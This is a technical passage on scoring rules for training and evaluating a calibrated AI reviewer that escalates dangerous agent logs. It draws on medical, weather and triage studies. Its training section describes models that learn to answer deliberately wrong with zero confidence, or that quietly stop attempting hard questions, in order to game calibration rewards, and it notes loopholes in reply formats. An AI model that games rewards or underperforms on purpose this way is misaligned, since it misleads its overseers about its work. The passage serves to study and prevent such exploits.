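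Zhu and colleagues propose the same kind of score for medicine, called the weighted Brier score, and interpret the weight as showing how the right threshold varies among patients. A young cancer patient may want surgery once the risk of progression reaches 10%, because a cure would bring many more years of life, while an older one may wait until 20%. Spreading the weight over a range of thresholds can account for both. The same approach works when managers disagree about how much worse a missed escalation is than a false one. If their answers range from 9 to 99 times as bad, most of the weight should go on thresholds between 1% and 10%.

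In another of their simulations, two perfectly calibrated models have the same ordinary Brier score (0.078 on the halved scale) and the same overall ability to rank patients, but one separates patients better at low risks. With weights that favour low thresholds (a = 2, b = 5), that model scores 0.073 and the other scores 0.096. A hospital that considers a missed disease worse than an unnecessary treatment should choose the model that scores 0.073, even though the usual summary scores are the same for both.

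The exact shape of the weight may not matter much. Zhu and colleagues tried several weights on data from a study of men with prostate cancer, supplemented by simulated variables. Two weights that peak at a threshold of 12.5%, one narrow and one broad, ranked the models the same way. The plain Brier score and a weight centred on higher thresholds produced a different ranking. They suggest choosing a weight by showing doctors patients with their estimated risks, asking which ones they would treat, and building the distribution of thresholds from the answers. A company could do the same with managers and work logs.

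Tailored scores are probably more useful for comparing reviewers than for training them. Buja and colleagues expect tailored scores to improve training most for simple models, such as linear ones, that can't fit the probabilities well everywhere, because the score then determines where they fit best. They expect smaller gains for flexible models, which can be accurate across the whole scale. Large language models are flexible. A tailored score also gives a model very little to learn from when its stated probabilities are far from the threshold.

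Developers also need to put the peak on the right scale. If they plan to correct the reviewer's reports for the real base rate, the decision depends on whether the uncorrected report exceeds 92.9%, so the peak belongs there. A peak at 5% would reward accuracy in a range where every planted log's corrected report falls well below the real threshold.

### Winkler's asymmetric rules

Winkler, by contrast, moved the weight because he wanted scores that measured skill and that people could compare between easy and hard situations. In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler (1994) points out that the usual rules are symmetric, meaning a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is one-half. Under the Brier score, that forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

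When danger is rare, a reviewer can get an excellent Brier score without being able to tell dangerous logs from safe ones. A reviewer that always reports the base rate has a mean score of 0.16 on the planted logs and 0.001 in real use. The second score is 160 times better only because danger is rarer in real use.

Winkler's asymmetric rules move the low point from 50% to a baseline b the designer chooses, such as the base rate. Developers can build a quadratic rule of this kind from the Brier score. They take the Brier penalty for a report of b, subtract the reviewer's penalty, and divide the result by (1 − b)² if the report is above the baseline or by b² if it is below. Higher scores are now better, with 0 for always reporting the baseline and 1 for a perfect forecast.

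With a baseline of 20%, an honest report of 6% has an expected score of 0.14²/0.2², or 0.49, and an honest report of 50% has an expected score of 0.3²/0.8², or 0.14. The 6% report scores higher because it goes 70% of the way from the baseline to 0%, while the 50% report goes less than 40% of the way from the baseline to 100%. Winkler applied a quadratic asymmetric rule to a large set of precipitation forecasts, where the same difficulty arises because some places are much drier than others.

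These rules are proper, but the baseline cannot replace a cost ratio. The quadratic rule has a constant weight of 2/b² below the baseline and 2/(1 − b)² above it, so a share of 1 − b of the total weight falls below the baseline. On the planted logs, that puts 80% of the weight on thresholds under 20%, including the intended one. In real use, with a baseline of 0.1%, it puts 99.9% of the weight on thresholds under 0.1%, which only someone with a cost ratio above 999 would use. The rule would measure skill relative to the base rate but would barely measure the quality of decisions at 5%.

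### Why multiplying the loss by 19 distorts the probability

Developers who consider a miss 19 times as bad may be tempted to take an ordinary score and multiply the penalty on every dangerous log by 19. The result is no longer proper. With the Brier score, the expected penalty becomes

19p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Setting the slope to zero gives 19p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so the best report satisfies

q/(1 − q) = 19 × p/(1 − p).

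The weight multiplies the odds that the reviewer should report. With a weight of 19, a log with a true 5% chance of danger has odds of 1 to 19, but the reviewer gets the best expected score by reporting odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The logarithmic score gives the same result.

| True chance of danger | Best report with a weight of 19 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

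The elementary score at 5% also penalizes a miss 19 times as heavily as a false escalation, but it is proper because that ratio matches the threshold at which it divides reports. Multiplying the penalties on dangerous logs by 19 breaks this match for every elementary score in the mixture. At the 50% threshold, for example, the two penalties were equal. Their ratio is now 19, which calls for a threshold of 5%, but the score still divides reports at 50%. To minimize the expected penalty from this score, the reviewer has to report at least 50% for every log whose true chance of danger is above 5%.

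Zhu and colleagues criticise an earlier weighted Brier score, which Gerds and colleagues published in 2008 and which gives diseased and healthy patients different weights in this way. They say its weights are hard to choose or interpret because the score doesn't fit the reasoning that links costs to thresholds.

The distortion doesn't harm decisions if the developers know about it and escalate when the report is above 50%. But if somebody reads the report as a real probability and applies the 5% threshold, they count the greater harm of a miss twice. A report of 5% means a true chance of about 0.28%, so the company would escalate as if a miss were 361 times as bad as a false escalation.

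To undo the distortion, developers divide the reported odds by the weight. If W is the weight on dangerous logs relative to benign ones, the true probability is

p = q/(q + W(1 − q)).

With W = 19, a report of 50% becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 5%. The formula assumes that the reviewer has learned to give the best report under the weighted score, so developers should check the corrected figures against planted logs. They should also keep the reports unrounded, because a small difference between high reports can mean a large difference after correction. A report of 98% corresponds to a true 72%, and a report of 99% to a true 84%.

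Weighting the two classes is legitimate when it corrects the base rate, as in the previous section. With the Brier or logarithmic score, reporting the probability of danger in real use then earns the best expected score. These weights can affect the stated probability because they describe how common danger is, but the harm from missing it should affect only the threshold.

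## Training a model to state that probability

Developers can also use a proper score as a training signal, so that a model learns to state honest probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where a language model writes an answer and then states its confidence. The usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the same whether a correct answer was well-founded or a lucky guess, and whether a wrong answer was confident or hesitant, so it doesn't train the model to report doubt.

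### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such a reason. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it reports 30%, its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. If it reports 90%, the expected reward falls to −0.27. In general, an honest model with a probability p of being right expects p², so it also gains by finding a better answer.

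Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Their baselines included the original model, a model trained only for correctness, and the second model paired with a classifier trained to predict whether its answers were right.

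The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
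| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 compared with training for correctness only, and accuracy barely changed (72.7% against 72.9%). On five unfamiliar datasets, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%.

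The results on unfamiliar datasets matter more for planted cases, because planted logs may not resemble real ones. RLCR is clearly better on those datasets than training for correctness only, but its average gap of 21 points is far too large for a company that wants to escalate at 5%.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tries to reduce this gap by asking the model for a second number, its confidence in its own reasoning. It keeps the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is correct and with the square of the reasoning confidence if it is wrong. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks of other kinds. Training for correctness only gave a calibration error of 0.50 and an accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 0.20 and 46.0% for RLCR and 0.16 and 47.3% for RL-ARC.

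However, the extra penalty makes the reward improper, because a model can reduce the penalty by lowering both numbers. If the added terms have the same weight as the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the best expected reward by reporting 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the probabilities that overconfident models report, which would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

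### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

RLCR is safe with the Brier penalty because that penalty never exceeds the one point for a correct answer. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can sometimes get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong. For the earlier answer with a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt under the logarithmic penalty has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence near zero gets a reward of about 0, because it forgoes the point for correctness but incurs almost no penalty. An honest attempt is the better choice only when the model has at least a 65% chance of being right.

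Damani and colleagues built a small task to test this. The model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer −1, which was always wrong. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its calibration was perfect. When trained with the Brier penalty, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. This did not happen with the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, where the model trained with it answered 59.5% of the questions correctly.

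Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on ordinary datasets. They call it confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) never positive, and
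f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches zero.

The first line is the test for a proper score from the previous section, with h equal to minus the weight on each threshold. The second line requires that a correct answer with almost no confidence earn at least as much as a wrong one. Because f never falls and g never rises as confidence rises, a correct answer then earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. RLCR just meets this requirement, because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. Doubling its Brier penalty changes those rewards to −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A deliberate error with zero confidence then earns more on average than an honest answer whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

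Tan and colleagues trained several small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on four groups of questions.

| Reward | Mathematics (BigMath), hard | Mathematics (DeepMath-103K), easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
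| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

On DeepMath-103K, both unsafe rewards caused accuracy to collapse completely. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty lost about two-thirds of its correct answers to easy questions and nine-tenths of those to hard ones, which suggests that it stopped trying to answer mainly the questions it predicted it would get wrong. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This selective collapse is harder to notice than a total one, because overall accuracy can still rise during training.

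The last row shows a simple fix, which is to cut the penalty to about a fifth. An honest attempt then earns more than a deliberate error whenever the chance of being right is above about 1.3%. To cover chances lower than that, Tan and colleagues suggest clipping reported confidence at a minimum of about 0.5%, so that a deliberate error also carries a small penalty and never earns more than an honest attempt. Nobody has yet explained why the same logarithmic penalty did so much damage here and so little in the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, who suspect that the data and the size of the model both matter.

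Meeting the conditions guarantees only that the best policy is honest, and training may not find that policy. A model trained with one reward that meets them, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, scored only 33% on the easy DeepMath-103K questions.

### Why planted cases remove this exploit

In question answering, a model that must predict whether its own answer is correct can make the prediction easy by writing nonsense, which is certain to be wrong. A reviewer can't do this with a planted log, because the log is labeled dangerous or benign before the reviewer reads it. None of these experiments used planted logs, but by the definition of a proper score, a reviewer that can't change the label gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

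Suppose the reviewer believes that a log has a 30% chance of danger. Reporting 30% gives an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.61, and reporting 0.1% gives 2.07. The reviewer chooses only which probability to report, so developers don't need to add a point for correctness, and they can use either the Brier or the logarithmic score without capping the penalty.

The reply format can make the exploit possible again. Suppose the developers ask for a verdict and a confidence in that verdict, and use the RLCR reward with a logarithmic penalty. If the only verdicts are "dangerous" and "benign", the reviewer still does best by choosing the more likely one. But if it may also write "unclear", which never matches the label, it can use the same exploit as the model that answered −1. When its best verdict has a 60% chance of being right, giving that verdict with 60% confidence has an expected reward of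 −0.07, while "unclear" with zero confidence gets 0. The developers can avoid this by asking directly for the probability of danger.

A reply with no number should get at least as large a penalty as the worst valid report. If the scoring program skips those logs instead, the reviewer gets a penalty of 0 for writing nothing, which is lower than the expected penalty for an honest report on any uncertain log.

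### Wrong labels and ignored probabilities

A mislabelled log can distort training even if the reviewer is honest. Suppose the writers of a "benign" log overlooked a real danger, and the reviewer correctly reports a 99.9% probability of danger. The logarithmic score penalises that report ten times as much as a report of 50%, while the Brier score penalises it only four times as much.

The difference is larger in the training updates. A model usually computes its probability from an internal score, the log-odds, and each planted log pushes that score up or down. If the label is y, the size of the push is |q − y| under the logarithmic score and 2|q − y|q(1 − q) under the Brier score. For the mislabelled log these are 0.999 and 0.002, so the logarithmic score pushes the model hard towards the wrong answer, while the Brier score barely moves it. The drawback is that the Brier score also provides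 almost no correction when the reviewer gives a probability of 0.1% to a correctly labelled danger.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) add the two scores together for this reason in *Narrow Decision Models*. They argue that the logarithmic part strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the bounded Brier part keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. But the sum of a bounded penalty and an unbounded one is still unbounded. For the mislabelled log above, the combined push is 1.001, almost the same as from the logarithmic score alone. The Brier part does increase the weight of uncertain cases, by up to half.

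Developers can deal with wrong labels more directly by sorting the planted logs by penalty and rereading those with the highest penalties. If the reviewer is good, many of the 16 mislabelled logs in the earlier example would be near the top of the list.

The reviewer may also act inconsistently with the probability it states. If it states a probability and then separately decides whether to escalate, scoring the probability does not train it to base the decision on that probability. It could report a 30% chance of danger and still pass the log. Damani and colleagues found a similar mismatch within single replies. A model they had trained on mathematics often reached the right answer to a general question in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the instructions raised its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 43.8% to 49.8%.

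The simplest solution is to have ordinary software compare the model's stated probability with the threshold. Antunes and colleagues do this in a system that routes court communications to legal departments and sends doubtful cases to a person. Their model produces two measures of confidence, but only one governs each decision, so the two can't conflict. If an AI agent has to decide for itself mid-task, developers also need to score its actions. They can count how often it passes a planted log despite stating a probability above the threshold.

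### Scoring the probability directly

In RLCR, the model writes its answer and its confidence in words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, which scores sampled replies. A reviewer of planted logs can be trained without sampling if its probability is computed directly from its internal scores. Because the developers know the label, they can calculate exactly how a small change to each parameter would change the penalty, and adjust the parameters accordingly.

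Typed decision models, a new kind of system, work this way. They take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer without generating any text. The first was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that TypeSafe has disclosed its use of proper scores but not the full training procedure.

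Antunes and colleagues show how closely the two routes are related, crediting the result to the author of an open version of RLCD. Suppose the model gives each answer a a probability pₐ, and let cₐ be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The training procedure samples one answer according to these probabilities and pays a reward of cₐ − pₐ, which it treats as a fixed number. The average update is

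Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²,

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The first step uses the fact that pₐ∇log pₐ equals ∇pₐ. On average, then, the sampled reward moves the model by half the gradient of the Brier score, in the direction that lowers it. (The sum here covers both "dangerous" and "benign", so with two answers it is twice the Brier score used earlier.)

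Sampling adds noise to the update but doesn't change its average. Suppose the model gives a dangerous planted log a 6% probability of danger. In 6% of samples it picks "dangerous", and the update raises its log-odds of danger by 0.88. In the other 94% it picks "benign", and the update raises them by 0.06. The average increase is 0.106. Calculating the update directly gives 0.106 every time.

Three comparisons from 2026 favour the direct route or find little difference:

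- Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, trained models to answer questions about biomedical texts. An open version of RLCD scored 2.5 to 3.0 points lower than plain training on the logarithmic score, on a scale of accuracy adjusted for guessing. After he rescaled each model's confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses a held-out set of labelled cases, no method was clearly better calibrated than the logarithmic score.
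- Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tested a typed decision model on 10,027 decisions. Direct training on the sum of the two scores gave an accuracy of 72.0%, and reinforcement learning after a short period of direct training gave 71.7%, a difference that could be chance.
- *StartLux-Decision* (2026) compares an exact method with training on the logarithmic score alone. The exact method reduced calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points. Sampling answers produced a similar overall benchmark score but no improvement in calibration.

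Deka traced most of the lost accuracy to how the open version scales its rewards, so these results don't show that sampling is always worse. The open version adds random noise to the model's internal scores, rewards the changes that help, and divides the rewards by their spread. As training reduces the noise, the differences between rewards shrink, but the division enlarges them again, so the noisy part of the update comes to dominate. An estimator without the division recovered most of the lost accuracy. The exact method in *StartLux-Decision* also includes terms that aren't proper scores, so its gain in calibration doesn't come from a proper score alone.

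Sampling is still necessary when the label depends on what the system does. Antunes and colleagues give the example of sending a communication to one department, which reveals whether that department was the right one but not, if it was wrong, which one was right. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a typed decision model that is trained directly on known labels, and with a sampled version of the Brier reward when only the result of an action is available. A company could likewise train directly on its planted logs and use the sampled reward for its real ones, where it learns the truth only about the logs that somebody opens.

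Sampling is also useful if the reviewer reasons in words before it gives a number, because developers can't calculate an exact gradient through its choice of words. Written reasoning may be worth using despite this, since on the six unfamiliar datasets the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21 when it analysed its uncertainty first and 0.26 when Damani and colleagues told it not to. The classifier, which learned directly from labels, had an error of 0.24, so RLCR's advantage over it seems to come from the written analysis rather than from sampled rewards. Developers who want both written reasoning and an exact gradient for the final probability can sample the reasoning, read the probability of danger from the model's internal scores at the end, and train that last step directly on the label.

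## Scoring graded responses

An AI reviewer usually has options between passing a log and alerting a person immediately, such as noting the log for routine review later in the week. A note takes less of people's time than an alert, so it suits small problems and mild suspicions. Weather services issue warnings in levels for similar reasons, and health chatbots tell people to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital.

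Suppose the developers divide the 200 dangerous planted logs into 120 that warrant a note and 80 emergencies that warrant an alert. The other 800 logs are harmless. With three responses and three true levels, the developers have nine outcomes to score instead of four.

### How partial credit can favour the middle level

If the developers accept any response within one level of the correct one, a reviewer can get full marks by responding to all 1,000 logs with a note, without reading them. A note is the middle of the three levels, so it is never more than one level off. That reviewer would never alert anyone to the 80 emergencies.

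Half credit causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an exact answer earns one point and an answer one level off earns half a point. If a log has a 45% chance of being harmless, a 10% chance of warranting a note and a 45% chance of being an emergency, a note has an expected score of 0.55, while each of the other two responses has an expected score of 0.50. Yet few people would want a reviewer to wait until later in the week to look at a log that has a 45% chance of being an emergency.

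Keeping the penalties for the extreme errors at 1 for a needless alert and 19 for carrying on in an emergency doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on the penalties for a note. In the table, each log is assumed to be either harmless or an emergency.

| Penalty for noting a harmless log | Penalty for only noting an emergency | Chance of an emergency at which a note is best |
|---|---|---|
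| 0.5 | 9.5 | Never (it only ties, at 5%) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.4% to 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6% to 47% |
| 0 | 0 | Always |

If the penalties for a note are exactly halfway between those for escalating and for doing nothing, a note never scores better than both. Slightly lower penalties make a note the best response to doubtful logs, and much lower ones make it the best response to almost every log.

Tests of medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, often give partial credit. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 chose the exact level in 77.3% of responses, and counting other acceptable levels raised its score to 88.7%. The benchmark fixed the acceptable levels in advance and reports severe under-triage separately, which makes the higher score harder to misread. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker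 with historical triage-related adverse events* counts a response as safe if its urgency is right or too high, so a checker that sent everyone to hospital would score 100% for safety. The symptom checker it tested chose the right urgency in 356 of 390 trials (91%), and nine trials with too high an urgency raised its safety score to 94%.

One health chatbot tended to choose the middle levels of urgency, although nobody has traced this to a scoring rule. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 written cases in 16 versions each and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. Where only one level was correct, the chatbot chose it for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who should do so within 48 hours, but for only 35% of patients who could stay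 at home and 48% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that its training data may contain too few extreme cases. However, the emergency figure comes from two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed none of the emergencies in an extra test of textbook cases such as stroke.

### The FIRM score

Taggart and colleagues designed a score for graded warnings in which the best response follows from a cost ratio. They call it the FIRM score, for "fixed risk multicategorical". Its designer makes three choices:

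- The boundaries between levels, on some measurable scale. For work logs, the scale could be the damage that would follow if nobody stepped in, with a note warranted above $100 and an alert above $10,000.
- A weight for each boundary, which says how much it matters to be on the right side of it.
- A single risk parameter α, between 0 and 1. At every boundary, a miss costs α/(1 − α) times as much as a false alarm.

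A response that is too low at a boundary with weight w has a penalty of αw, and one that is too high has a penalty of (1 − α)w. A response two levels from the truth is on the wrong side of two boundaries, so the penalties add up. If the levels run from 0 to N and boundary k lies just below level k, responding at level i when the true level is j costs

α × (wᵢ₊₁ + … + wⱼ) if i is below j,
(1 − α) × (wⱼ₊₁ + … + wᵢ) if i is above j,
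0 if i = j.

A cost ratio of 19 corresponds to α = 0.95. The penalties below use a weight of 1 at the note boundary and 4 at the alert boundary.

| Response | Harmless log | Log that warrants a note | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Note | 0.05 | 0 | 3.80 |
| Alert | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Multiplying every entry by 20 gives the units of the running example, in which the penalty is 1 for a needless note and 19 for a missed one. Noting everything is no longer a safe policy, because its total penalty on the planted logs is 344 in the table's units, compared with 224 for alerting on everything.

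The reviewer minimizes the expected penalty by choosing the highest level for which the probability that the log warrants at least that level exceeds 1 − α. Each boundary between levels is a two-way choice in which the penalty is αw for a miss and (1 − α)w for a false alarm, so the threshold rule derived earlier applies. The weight w cancels out, leaving a threshold of 1 − α. A log can't be more likely to warrant an alert than to warrant at least a note, so a log that clears the alert boundary also clears the note boundary, and the separate choices always combine into one level.

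Suppose a log has a 90% chance of being harmless, a 6% chance of warranting a note and a 4% chance of being an emergency.

| Response | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 4.75 = 0.247 |
| Note | 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 3.80 = 0.197 |
| Alert | 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.237 |

A note is the best response. The rule gives the same answer without the table, because the log has a 10% chance of warranting at least a note, which is above the 5% threshold, and a 4% chance of warranting an alert, which is below it.

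Raising the weight on the alert boundary from 4 to 40 would still leave a note as the best response to this log, because the weight multiplies the penalties for both needless and missed alerts. To make the reviewer alert more readily, a manager has to raise α. At α = 0.97, for example, the threshold is 3% and this log warrants an alert.

The weights can change which reviewer scores better. Suppose one reviewer writes a note instead of raising an alert for 20 of the 80 emergencies, and another carries on without a note for 25 of the 120 logs that warrant one. Neither makes other errors. With equal weights, the first reviewer scores better, with a total penalty of 19 against 23.75. With a weight of 4 on the alert boundary, the first reviewer's penalty rises to 76.

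Taggart and colleagues warn that equal weights can hide poor performance at the highest level, because few cases reach it. If designers can't estimate the costs, they suggest weighting each boundary in inverse proportion to how often cases exceed it over a fixed reference period. Of the planted logs, 200 exceed the note boundary and 80 exceed the alert boundary, which would give weights of 1 and 2.5.

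### Two rain forecasts with nearly equal scores

Taggart and colleagues tested the score on the New South Wales rainfall forecasts described earlier, this time with two levels of warning. "Heavy" rain meant more than 50 mm in a day, and "very heavy" more than 100 mm. They used weights of 1 and 4 and α = 0.75, so the penalty for a miss was three times that for a false alarm. The table shows total penalties calculated from their published counts for 78,713 forecasts.

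| Forecasts | Penalty from misses | Penalty from false alarms | Total | Share from misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 483 | 72 | 555 | 87% |
| Official, edited by meteorologists | 281 | 287 | 567 | 49% |

The totals differ by about 2%, which could easily be chance, but the errors are very different. The automated system did not warn strongly enough on many wet days, while the meteorologists warned too often.

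The near tie depends on how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. By the same counts, the official warnings have the lower total whenever a miss has more than about 3.2 times the weight of a false alarm, which is just above the chosen ratio of 3. At a ratio of 19, the official warnings as issued would have a total about a third lower than the automated ones.

The split between misses and false alarms also suggested that the cut-offs needed adjusting. Taggart and colleagues tried alternatives to the original 25%. The official forecasts did best at 34%, which improved their score by 7%, and the automated ones did best at 16%, which improved theirs by 3%. With these cut-offs the official forecasts came out slightly ahead, although the researchers chose them using the same two years of data they scored the forecasts on. Developers who compare AI reviewers by total penalty alone could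 likewise reject the one with better judgement because its cut-off was badly set.

### Discounts for near misses

The FIRM score treats all emergencies alike. If the reviewer only notes a log, the penalty is the same whether the damage would be $10,100 or $1 million. Taggart and colleagues offer a version with a discount for cases close to a boundary. If y is the true damage, θ is the boundary and a is the distance over which the discount applies, the penalties at that boundary become

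miss: αw × min(y − θ, a),
false alarm: (1 − α)w × min(θ − y, a).

With a = $2,000, only noting a log that would cause $10,500 of damage gets a quarter of the full penalty.

The discount also changes which response is best. Suppose a log has a 6% chance of causing $10,100 of damage and otherwise causes none. Under the original score, the reviewer should alert someone, because 6% is above the threshold. With the discount, the expected penalty at the alert boundary, before weighting, is 0.06 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.7 for missing the emergency and 0.94 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 94 for a needless alert, so the reviewer should now only leave a note.

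If a has no limit, the penalty keeps growing with the distance, so a small chance of a disaster can determine the response. Under the original score, a log with a 4% chance of causing $100,000 of damage does not warrant an alert. Without a limit, the expected penalties at the alert boundary are 3,420 for missing the emergency and 480 for a needless alert, so the reviewer should alert someone.

Taggart and colleagues think that the discount often describes economic losses better than the plain cost-loss model does. But it requires developers to know the amount of damage for every planted log, so they can no longer read the penalty from a table of levels. The reviewer also has to calculate a Huber quantile, a less familiar summary of the possible damage, instead of applying a simple 5% rule.

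### Different cost ratios at different levels

A company might want one cost ratio for notes and another for alerts. Taggart and colleagues advise against using different ratios in a single public warning service unless they reflect the actual costs to a specific user. Different ratios make the rule harder to explain, and the best response can jump from the lowest level to the highest.

In their example, the lowest, middle and highest levels have chances of 16%, 68% and 16%. The designers set α to 0.1 at the lower boundary and 0.9 at the upper one, with equal weights. Going above the lower boundary therefore requires a probability above 90%, while going above the upper one requires only 10%. The chance of at least the middle level is 84%, too low for the lower boundary, but the 16% chance of the highest level is enough for the upper one, so no single level satisfies both conditions. The lowest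 and highest levels each have an expected penalty of 0.227, while the middle level has one of 0.286, even though it is by far the most likely to be right.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) avoid the conflict by having the forecaster give a separate probability range for each severity instead of choosing a single level. The score checks each range against its own threshold, and the service issues the highest warning that any of them triggers.

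They illustrate this with a fictional town on a river. At 3 metres the water covers a causeway, and residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm. At 4 metres the primary school closes, and a miss is three times as bad. At 6 metres a third of the town is cut off, and a miss is four times as bad. The thresholds for issuing a warning are therefore 50%, 25% and 20%. If the river has a 45% chance of exceeding 3 metres, a 30% chance of exceeding 4 and a 10% chance of exceeding 6, the town gets the 4-metre warning, even though the chance of exceeding 3 metres is too low for the mildest warning. An AI reviewer could work the same way, with one probability for "at least a note" and another for "an alert".

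Each severity category must include all the worse ones. Taggart and Wilke compare a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather with one that has an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If the service considers each category separately and warns at 10%, only the milder forecast triggers a warning. If "moderate" means "moderate or worse", the first forecast has a 27% chance of it and also triggers a warning.

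They also advise choosing the weights before the evaluation and telling forecasters what they are. In the river example, the weights are 1, 3 and 10. When Taggart and Wilke scored forecasts of a 2023 cyclone in Queensland, changing the weights reversed the ranking of two forecasting systems, so anyone who chose the weights afterwards could have decided which system ranked higher.

### Asking for more information first

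Some logs look alarming only because the reviewer lacks a fact. In the earlier example, an agent deleted a database at midnight on an administrator's orders. The reviewer could look for the order before escalating.

In the simple choice between escalating and passing, a false escalation has a penalty of 1 and a missed escalation has a penalty of 19. We can add a third option, asking for a check that always settles whether the log is dangerous, with a penalty of 0.3 whatever the answer. If p is the probability of danger, the expected penalty is 19p for passing the log and 1 − p for escalating it. Asking is therefore better than passing when p > 0.3/19, or about 1.6%, and better than escalating when p < 1 − 0.3, or 70%.

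| Chance of danger | Pass | Escalate | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Pass |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 80% | 15.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Escalate |

Asking helps most at the old threshold of 5%, because passing and escalating have the same expected penalty there. If the penalty for asking were 0.95 or more, asking would never be worthwhile.

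Asking can reduce the expected penalty considerably even when danger is rare. With the skill assumed throughout, the reviewer would ask about 96 or so of 10,000 real logs. Its expected penalty would be about 109, and it would catch 58% of the dangers, compared with 138 and 40% for the best single threshold. Staff would receive only about six logs, nearly all of them dangerous.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if all errors carry the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for declining. The classifier should decline when the probability of the positive class is between c and 1 − c, so at c = 0.2 it declines between 20% and 80%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only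 with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

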